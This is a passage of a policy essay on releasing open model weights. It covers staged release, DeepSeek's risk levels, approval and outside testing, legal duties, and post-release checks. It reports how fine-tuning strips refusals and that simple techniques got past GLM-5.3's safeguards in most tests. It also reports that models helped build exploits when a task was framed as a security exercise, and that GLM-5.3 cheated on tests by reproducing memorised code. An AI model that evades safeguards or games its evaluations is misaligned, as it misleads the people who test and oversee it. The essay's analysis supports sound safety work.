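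The developer must also consider what other versions of the model people can access. If it hosts the full model while publishing the reduced one, someone can collect the full model's answers and train the reduced version on them. If it has already published an earlier, unreduced version, someone could merge that version with the reduced one. Testers should try both methods before the developer claims that the reduction will last.

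If the reduction lasts, this route can serve many users better than hosting. For example, a hospital that wants to summarise patient records on its own computers doesn't need a model that can break into a network.

### Publishing after a delay

Delaying a release may allow time for more tests or better defences. *Beyond the Binary* cites OpenAI's decision in 2025 to postpone its planned open-weight model over safety concerns. The company released the model, gpt-oss, that August.

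A developer can tie the delay to a date or to a condition. If it sets a date, hospitals and software makers know how long they have to prepare, but commercial partners may treat the date as a promise, and the developer may feel unable to postpone again. A condition such as "after an outside team has tried to retrain the model" makes the release depend on evidence, but users cannot plan for it. A sensible compromise is to announce the earliest possible date along with the conditions that must hold by then.

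### What hosted use cannot reveal

A year of uneventful hosting shows how the public uses a model, which jailbreaks spread and whether the filters work. That is not enough to establish that the weights are ready to release, because everyone in that year used the model with its refusals in place and was monitored by a company that could close their accounts.

Hosted use does not show what the model would do after someone removed its refusals, retrained it on dangerous data or merged it with another model. It also does not show what a misuser could achieve with unlimited attempts. A hosted fine-tuning service reveals more, but only about the training methods the provider offers and the data its checks allow.

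The people of most concern are the least likely to appear in the logs, because anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for a version they can run in private. A developer would therefore expect not to see them in the logs, whether or not the weights would help them.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a developer puts the chance that a release would be dangerous at 5%. It thinks that a year of hosting would pass without a serious incident in 95% of cases if the weights were safe to publish, and in 90% if they were not. After an uneventful year, the chance of danger is

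(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.7%

A year of hosting has lowered the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. A clean result from the stronger test in that example lowered it to 1.2%.

Finding serious misuse of a hosted model is more informative than finding none. If users with ordinary accounts are already getting serious help with attacks, people with the weights will get at least as much. A developer can therefore use hosting to find reasons not to release the weights, but it needs to test modified weights directly before releasing them.

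### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because, it said, people could use the model for harm as well as good. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

The order was sensible because defenders saw the model before the public did and every step except the last was reversible. However, the account comes from a framework that Z.AI co-wrote, and it omits what the partners found and what result would have stopped the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier stages had any effect on the decision.

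Researchers later used GLM-5.3 to produce Firefox exploits. This shows that a model can pass through every stage and still have serious offensive abilities, though it does not prove that Z.AI was wrong to publish the model.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has been one of the most prominent publishers of open weights, and Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* notes that it had released nearly all its large models openly. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy sets conditions for future releases and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

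DeepSeek separately assesses whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the website or API does not authorise publishing the weights. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model to customers for years without making it available for download.

Within each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the leading open-weight models and the leading models overall, then uses the result to place it at one of three levels (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

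| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and obtains approval from its ethics committee |
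| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis also shows a documented safety margin between the residual risk and the red line |

At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release. If it finds the residual risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), it can then pause it, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

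DeepSeek also tests models without the filters its hosted service uses. Press accounts differ on which models need this test. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that it applies to every model the company plans to publish, while the Chinese technology site IT之家 lists it as a condition at L2. The broader rule would be safer, because a model can be weaker than its open competitors and still be dangerous without filters.

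Either way, the test leaves refusal training in place, so it cannot replace a worst-case estimate made on modified weights.

The policy has several strengths. It sets levels by risk area, so a mediocre overall ranking can't hide an exceptional ability in, say, chemistry. The company examines both what a model can do and what it tends to do, which distinguishes a model able to deceive people from one inclined to. For each harm it identifies, the company records the severity, likelihood, and uncertainty, and how much the model adds, both alone and cumulatively.

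### How a model can change level without changing

The level DeepSeek assigns to a model depends on how well competitors' models perform. Suppose a new model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, while the best open-weight model solves 50% and the best closed model solves 75%. The new model is at L2. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that solves 65%, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and the company can publish it without analysing it against the red lines.

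Such changes can happen quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Within a day, the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That ranking does not measure danger, but an equally large jump in hacking ability would move DeepSeek's L1 boundary just as fast.

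Judging a release by how much risk it adds to that of models already available makes some sense, because a weaker model adds less risk once people can download a more dangerous one. But this approach also lets small increases in risk accumulate from one release to the next.

The boundary between L2 and L3 is harder to defend. 刘 describes the upper comparison group as frontier models available through controlled channels, meaning models hosted by their developers. If DeepSeek's model solves 76% of the hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 75%, DeepSeek's model is at L3. If an American company then launches a hosted model that solves 85%, DeepSeek's model drops to L2 and no longer needs a documented margin. Yet nobody can download the American model, so its launch does not make DeepSeek's release safer. The American model may even help misusers less than DeepSeek's would, because its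 developer can block them.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues for assessing Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail. DeepSeek partly does this by comparing L2 and L3 models with red lines. It could fix much of the remaining problem by requiring the same analysis for L1 models above a fixed level of capability, and a margin for every model near a red line.

### Red lines and margins that outsiders cannot see

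DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. It has few alternatives, since nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted catastrophes to derive a limit from data. But experts can disagree widely, and those who already know a model's results may set the line just beyond them. DeepSeek could guard against this by having experts describe, before testing starts, the unacceptable outcome and the test results that would indicate it.

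DeepSeek also keeps its record of the margin at L3 internal, so a reader cannot judge whether the distance from a red line is wide or trivial. 程 asks how the company will quantify the margin. If the residual risk is uncertain by a factor of ten, a margin of 20% gives almost no assurance that the risk is below the red line.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release, confirming that it assessed the model and summarising the results and its reasons for going ahead. That could be enough to let readers spot a weak decision, if the summary gives the size of the margin and the assumptions behind it.

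SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* described internal tests in 2025 whose results DeepSeek had not published. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the accompanying documents and pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had done any. DeepSeek has since begun to change its practice. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia AI published the results in November 2026.

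DeepSeek is typical. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, or about 31 models, came with published safety results. Many of the others were probably too weak to matter, but the figure shows how little safety information outsiders usually have.

### Zones, tiers and the most open option

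Other proposals start from different questions. The table compares them with DeepSeek's policy.

| Proposal | What determines openness | When the weights can become public |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Capability compared with existing models, then distance from red lines | At L1 after a safety assessment, with more conditions at L2 and L3 |
| Tse and colleagues | Residual risk, including the risk from modified versions | In the green zone, where that risk is broadly acceptable |
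| *Beyond the Binary* | How much safety the developer has demonstrated | When credible evidence shows that it can mitigate the risks |
| Thinking Machines | The evidence about the model and about society's defences | When open weights are the most open option the evidence supports |

Suppose a model matches the best open-weight models in biology. Tests suggest that its risk is tolerable as long as a host monitors its use, but not if someone retrains it for misuse. Tse and colleagues would put it in the yellow zone, so the developer could host it or offer restricted access but not publish it outright. *Beyond the Binary* and Thinking Machines would also keep the weights private, because the evidence supports only monitored use.

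DeepSeek would place the same model at L2 and could publish it if the ethics committee judged that it stayed clear of the red line. A careful committee would probably refuse to allow publication. But if a rival published a model that was better at biology, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, and the decision would depend on the ordinary safety assessment. Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, the rival's release would reduce the marginal risk, but the developer would still have to show that the risk from modified versions was broadly acceptable.

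Thinking Machines' rule sounds more favourable to openness than the others because under it the developer chooses the most open option available, but its effect depends on how the developer interprets "the evidence supports". A developer that treats an absence of bad results as support will publish almost anything, while one that wants positive evidence from tests on modified weights will behave much like a developer using the zones. The company acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step, how to treat uncertainty or how to measure whether society is ready.

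*Beyond the Binary* calls for shared standards to settle such questions. It argues that formal international standards are too slow for AI and proposes that government AI safety institutes develop thresholds and test methods in the meantime. As an example of the need, it compares two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on a general index of capability. A general index is weak evidence of danger, so the two models may not have been equally risky. Still, a scheme that only one company adopts will have limited effect if its competitors publish comparable models.

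### What should permit each wider step

The table lists suggestions for what a developer should know before each step from one form of access to the next, and what should make it stop. The zones and levels give little guidance on these steps.

| Next step | Evidence that should permit it | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | The developer has tested for dangerous capabilities, and its accounts and logs work | It cannot detect or cut off misuse by a partner |
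| Hosted access for the public | The full service withstands determined attacks, and defenders have had time to act on what they found | Users can get serious help with a severe harm, and the host cannot block it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Testers have tried to create harmful versions with the tools on offer, and the host's checks caught them | Harmful versions pass the checks |
| Weights for vetted users | A worst-case study is complete, recipients have good security, and the developer could accept a leak | A leak would cross a red line |
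| Public weights | Skilled outside testers have modified the model, and the estimated risk stays below the limit by the required margin | Any plausible modification would take the risk over the limit |

A developer does not have to follow this order or complete every stage. It could let researchers study the weights on its own machines before giving the public any access, or keep a model at the hosted stage permanently.

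The developer should require much stronger evidence for the last two steps, because at that point it can no longer correct a mistake by changing the service or shutting it down.

The last step also requires the developer to compare its model with others again. A model that was far ahead of every open alternative when testing began may have several close to it by the time testing ends. The new comparison should not change the developer's absolute limit.

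Before each stage, a developer should decide what it wants to learn and check that the stage can provide the evidence. If it plans to host a model for defenders for three months, it should decide beforehand which flaws they should look for and how many fixes must reach users before it widens access. Three more months of hosting will reveal almost nothing about whether a safeguard survives retraining, so a developer that wants to know this should spend the time retraining the model instead.

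## Approval, outside review and legal duties

Someone has to approve each step that widens access to the model. Publishing the weights needs the most careful approval because it cannot be undone.

### The approval file

Whoever approves a release has probably not run the tests and will rely on a written file. The table shows what that file might contain for the fictional developer in the earlier example, after its model passed the stronger test.

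| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Actors assumed | A graduate microbiologist working alone and a group of five criminal hackers, each using a copy that a funded team has retrained |
| Worst-case results | The retrained model failed all 50 attempts at the key task, so its success rate could still be as high as 5.8% per attempt. The chance that the release is dangerous is 1.2%, with staff estimates from 0.2% to 2.2% |
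| Credit for safeguards | A 50% chance that the training-data filter fails if the model is capable; no credit for refusals |
| Baseline | The hosted version, plus the three best open-weight models after the same retraining |
| Rejected alternatives | Hosting, worth 3.8 units compared with 6.5 for publishing; withholding, worth nothing |
| Dissent | One tester thinks the filter would fail in 90% of capable models, which raises the chance of danger to 2.2% |
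| What would have changed the answer | A chance of danger above 2.1%, for instance because the test catches fewer than 63% of dangerous models |

The dissent is the most important entry here because the tester's 2.2% is just above the 2.1% limit. If the tester is right, the developer should host the model. A summary that gave only the 1.2% would hide that the decision depends on one disputed assumption. People who disagree should write their own entries, and the decision-maker should answer them in writing.

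The file should also identify the exact weights by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. A late round of training can change what a model does, so the developer needs a new approval if it changes the weights after approval. It also needs a new approval if the launch is delayed by several months, because the baseline will have changed.

Developers should publish part of the file. Tse and colleagues want model cards to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains despite the monitoring. They also cite proposals that developers prepare an emergency response plan before release.

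### Who should approve

The team that built the model knows it best and should help to write the file, but it should not decide alone. Its members may have worked towards the launch for a year. A delay hurts them immediately, while misuse would harm strangers, perhaps years later. Even honest members can get the answer wrong, because wanting to launch tends to bias decisions about which extra tests are worth running, whether an odd result is a bug and when to stop looking.

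In one reasonable arrangement, the product team makes the case for release, and a separate safety team, whose managers are not responsible for the launch date, writes the risk estimate. A named executive then makes the decision, because a large committee can leave nobody responsible. A board committee can block the release.

Each additional approval also makes the developer more likely to hold back a safe model. Suppose each of two reviewers would approve 20% of dangerous models and reject 10% of safe ones. If the developer requires both to approve and their errors are independent, it publishes only 4% of dangerous models but holds back 19% of safe ones. That trade is good for an irreversible release but may be poor for a routine update to a hosted model. If both reviewers read the same summary, their errors will not be independent, so the second reviewer should see the raw results.

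Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders, who are also responsible for revenue, can reject the group's advice. DeepSeek's ethics committee, which must approve some releases, is also internal to the company.

A company of fifteen people cannot staff all these roles. It could instead give an outside expert a contractual right to delay publication.

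### What outside testers need

To estimate worst-case capability, outside testers need the weights, or at least the ability to modify them on the developer's machines. They cannot do this through an ordinary API account. A version of the model without refusals would save them time. They also need written permission to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, since the developer's usual terms may forbid it, and an agreement on how to store or destroy the dangerous versions they create.

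Testers also need enough time. The EU Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as an example of an adequate period for most evaluations. Testers who have to build a training dataset first may need longer. The developer also needs time to act on the findings, so it should not announce a firm launch date before the testers' report arrives.

Testers should be free to publish their conclusions, their methods and the limits on their access, even if the developer dislikes the results. The developer can reasonably ask them, within a fixed period, to remove genuine trade secrets or instructions that would help someone misuse the model, but it should not be able to change their conclusions. If the developer commissions several teams of testers, the approval file should list all of them, because otherwise the developer could show the decision-maker only the most favourable report.

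Commitments to outside review vary between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. Both companies mainly host their models, though, so these ratings are weak evidence about tests on modified weights.

Government testing can help developers decide whether to release a model's weights, but it sometimes comes too late. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, the month after Z.AI released the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested, though NIST cautioned that this does not protect self-hosted copies. The assessment could not inform Z.AI's decision, but later developers can use it as a baseline.

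### How much testing is proportionate

Testing of this kind is expensive, and a developer may object that a regulator is asking for too much. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, address that objection for tests required under EU law. The two lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and they turn this principle into three conditions for an evaluation:

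- It is *suitable* if it gives enough information about the risk, which means that it is realistic, sensitive to changes in capability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It is *necessary* if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome.
- It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

The burden of an evaluation includes the money, computing power and staff time it takes, and how much it intrudes on the business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model.

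They illustrate the conditions with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run because it shows the model where the vulnerable code is. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and requires testers to set up several systems. CyberGym covers more flaws of more varied kinds and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, then the others if the result is unclear or worrying.

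Running the quick test first can save a lot of work. If the quick test takes 1 unit of work and the full one takes 20, running both on ten models takes 210 units. If the quick test rules out seven models, only three need the full test, and the total falls to 70.

For open weights, evaluators have to run the quick test after removing the model's refusals. Even then, a failure is reassuring only if the model falls well short of passing, because fine-tuning or better agent software could close a small gap.

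Giving testers the weights seems very intrusive to a company whose revenue depends on keeping them secret, but it imposes much less on a company that plans to release them publicly. The remaining concern is that the weights could leak before the company decides whether to release them.

Mougan and colleagues treat open availability as an early sign of risk that can help a regulator choose an evaluation when it has no better estimate. In judging whether the evaluation is too burdensome, they would also consider the provider's size, its release strategy and whether it created the constraint itself. For example, a company's promise to customers that it will launch next week does not by itself show that a month of testing is disproportionate.

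A small developer may be unable to afford a study like OpenAI's, and the cheap test may be enough for a weak model. If that test leaves serious doubt, a lack of money does not reduce the risk of releasing the weights. The developer could find a partner to pay for the study, or host the model without releasing its weights in the meantime.

The paper leaves open how much information is enough. A developer willing to write down its estimates can settle this as in the earlier worked example, by running a test only if the result could change the decision and is worth more than the test costs.

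### Where the law stands in December 2026

Most current rules on frontier models apply to hosted and open-weight releases alike, or leave open weights out.

| Rule | Status | Separate standard for published weights? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | No, but an open licence does not remove the main safety duties | Evaluate and reduce systemic risk, as well as disclose it |
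| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Publish a safety policy and follow it, and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Similar to California's |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly leaves open-weight models out | Early government access to covered models |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Yes, as recommendations | Shared rules for open-source communities and warnings to users |

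### The European Union

The EU AI Act goes furthest beyond disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence exempts its developer from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them.

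The Act does not set a stricter risk limit for published weights, but a publisher can find the same duty harder to meet because it cannot count filters or account checks as safeguards.

Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this some other way. A signatory that ignores the Code's safety margin therefore loses its easiest way to show compliance.

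Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule makes sense for a company that builds a product on the model, but it will do little about an anonymous person who posts an uncensored copy. They also say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

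### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a policy on catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. The act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers releasing weights.

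SB 53 lets a company decide how much risk to accept, but it can make the company's own limit enforceable. If a large developer's published policy sets a lower capability threshold for open weights and the company ignores it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The possibility of a penalty also gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to keep the policy vague.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have come closer to a release standard than anything in California's law, but later amendments dropped it.

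Illinois' SB 315 also concerns frontier developers. Before relying on it, a company should check its legal status and start date, whether the current text requires outside audits, and whether it counts posting weights as deployment.

### US federal policy

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of open weights. In that study, published in 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

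Federal concern about frontier models grew after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and the final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* says that a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities determines which models the order covers. A model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore fall outside it.

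The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials told companies on 4 August that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text disclaims any restriction on open models "once they've been released". That wording alone does not establish whether a developer should submit a model before release. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

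Participation may also be less voluntary than it sounds for companies that host their models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban in June on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such a ban could not stop people from using model weights they had already downloaded.

On 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These checks are also sensible for an open-weight release, but the accord is voluntary.

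Congress could go further by passing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill that would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems (Tech Policy Press, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*). Others favour openness. The Department of Energy has an initiative to promote open-weight models, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to pay American developers for open models that meet safety and performance criteria. The payments would give developers a reason to accept a separate standard for open weights. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

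### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published in September 2026, is guidance and does not set up a licensing system for releases. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations are specific to open models, but they mostly concern information and conduct, and they do not set a capability level at which a developer must keep the weights private.

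Concern about open models had been growing, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found it in a Chinese standards roadmap the year before. But according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, China's binding rules have mainly covered public online services inside the country. A company could therefore face closer regulation for running a chatbot in China than for posting the model's weights abroad.

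Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials see economic and diplomatic benefits in open models. They may also expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to block a release. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that AI had helped to create a novel pathogen, could change their minds. Even then, they might require filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of banning releases.

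## Checking the decision after release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still find out whether its estimates were right. If they were wrong, it can limit some of the harm and avoid repeating the mistake with its next model.

### What a developer can still do

| Action | What it can detect or achieve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow derivatives, the modified versions that people post | Which safeguards people remove, and what the modified versions can do | Versions that people keep private |
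| Collect incident reports | Real attempts to cause harm | Misuse that nobody notices, reports or traces to the model |
| Watch for misuse on its own hosted service | New methods that people may also be using on downloaded copies | People who avoid monitored services, and requests that look like legitimate work |
| Warn defenders | Time to fix known weaknesses | Weaknesses nobody has found, and organisations that are slow to install fixes |
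| Ask hosting sites to remove harmful versions | Fewer casual users find them | Existing downloads, and copies on other sites |
| Change the rule for the next model | A repeat of the same mistake becomes less likely | The model that is already public |

The most direct way to check a worst-case estimate is to test the modified versions of the model that other people publish. The developer can download the popular ones and run the tests it ran before release. If any of them scores higher than the version the developer fine-tuned for harm, the estimate was too low.

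Finding derivatives of a released model takes some work because people rename them. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a derivative came from, but a determined person can defeat these methods or remove identifying marks. Download counts indicate demand for an uncensored version, but they don't measure how people use it.

Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models, and the companies that run them, as the main remaining points of control. These sites and companies can check users' identities and monitor some use. But the original model's usage limits often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Removing a harmful version from a site may also push it somewhere the developer cannot count downloads, so the developer should keep a copy for testing before asking for its removal.

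Incident reports are the only item in the table that covers harm itself, but they can be hard to connect to a particular model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The same agent can often run on several models, so identifying the agent may not identify the model. Even if investigators do identify the model, the attackers might have done just as well with a different one.

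Warnings work best when they name a specific weakness. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger of flaws it had found using its AI systems. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the total as 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public at the time, and Z.AI notified the projects about the rest. This helps the projects on the list, but people using the same model can look for flaws in other software.

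### Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' machines. Until recently, exploiting this gap took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could now write such exploits by itself. They used GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources and tested it offline against the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public on the release date.

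All six attacks succeeded, the fastest after 12 hours. Opening a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer. The cost of about $1,000 per attack covers only the computing after setup. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including early experiments and building the test environment. It spent about the same amount on Google Chrome, where no attack succeeded.

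The study is strong evidence of capability because the model completed whole attacks on current versions of Firefox, a widely used browser. When one flaw was not enough to get past Firefox's protections, the model combined several. But skilled researchers did the preparation, and a real novice would probably need someone else to share a working setup. The model's failure on Chrome is weak evidence that Chrome is safe, and Ament and colleagues say that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

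The team encountered no refusals from any provider, including Z.AI's own service. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, so the result does not show how the model would respond to someone who admitted to planning a crime. They add that their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. This is a problem for any developer that hopes to learn about misuse from its hosted service, since an attacker could give the same explanation.

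The study did not look for actual harm and found none. It probably made Firefox users safer, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on an unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in its 27 October release. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. They advise software makers to ship fixes faster and to keep them private until they are ready to ship.

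### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested the previous model in the series, GLM-5.2, on tasks in cybersecurity and biology. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that involved offensive hacking, or biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

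That unfinished benchmark shows why capability and refusals need separate scores. Opus 4.7's refusals are good evidence about its safeguards, but they leave its hacking ability unmeasured. The tests measured GLM-5.2's ability without interference from refusals.

The absence of refusals hardly changes the worst case for downloaded weights. It mainly helps people with no technical skill, who do not have to find a jailbreak or an uncensored copy. SaferAI's results do not show whether any of these people have done harm, and much of the work the model did not refuse has legitimate uses.

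CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but also that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent. Both can be true because users only need a jailbreak for requests the model would otherwise refuse. Developers should therefore report refusals separately for each subject, along with how the testers worded their requests.

### Whether anyone could have predicted the results

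Z.AI's own test scores were a clear warning about GLM-5.3. The company announced the model on 14 August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety work. According to My Big Plunge, it had already reported that the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for real flaws, had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%. On a similar test with a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks, while GLM-5.2 completed 29.

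Results from closed models supported the same conclusion. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, had built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Adding the lag of four to seven months from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* to the April announcement gives August to November 2026, and Epoch AI's successful attacks fall within that period. The match is rough because Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI needed only one working attack for each Firefox release. Still, this forecast, made in July, would have been a good reason to test GLM-5.3 on Firefox before publishing it.

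GLM-5.2's test results would have been a poor guide to GLM-5.3's capabilities. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a set of 100 difficult exploit tasks on which GLM-5.2 had no successes and GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%. A score of zero does not show how close a model is to its first success, so a forecaster relying on this test would have had no trend to extend.

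Z.AI says it made these gains by keeping GLM-5.2's base model and expanding the training done after pretraining. A group with comparable skill, data and computing power might have achieved similar gains from GLM-5.2's publicly released weights. Few groups have those resources, but a worst-case estimate based only on the released version would have left out this possibility.

The safeguards also performed badly after release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but the security firm Irregular provides some independent confirmation. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in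 Irregular's tests. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Later tests can also show that a score was too high. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.AI tried during training to stop the model from exploiting loopholes in its tasks. Yet in separate tests after release, Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Pogorelec (2026) covers the same tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that remembers the answer to an old problem may do worse on a new one. This is less of a concern for Epoch AI's result, because the model had to produce attacks that worked on newly released software.

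Scores from different testers can look contradictory if the testers count success differently. Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, while Anthropic reported 50 successes in 410 attempts, or 12%. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, and Z.AI's higher figure probably includes credit for partial progress. Someone who compared the two numbers directly might conclude that the model had become weaker after release.

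### A retrospective review

A developer can learn from such results only if it wrote down what it expected. Before release, it should record the range of scores it expects on each important test, how confident it is in that range, and the date by which it expects the forecast to hold. It should also record what counts as a success, how many attempts the model gets, and what software surrounds it. Forecasts of events, such as how soon someone will post a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, are useful too.

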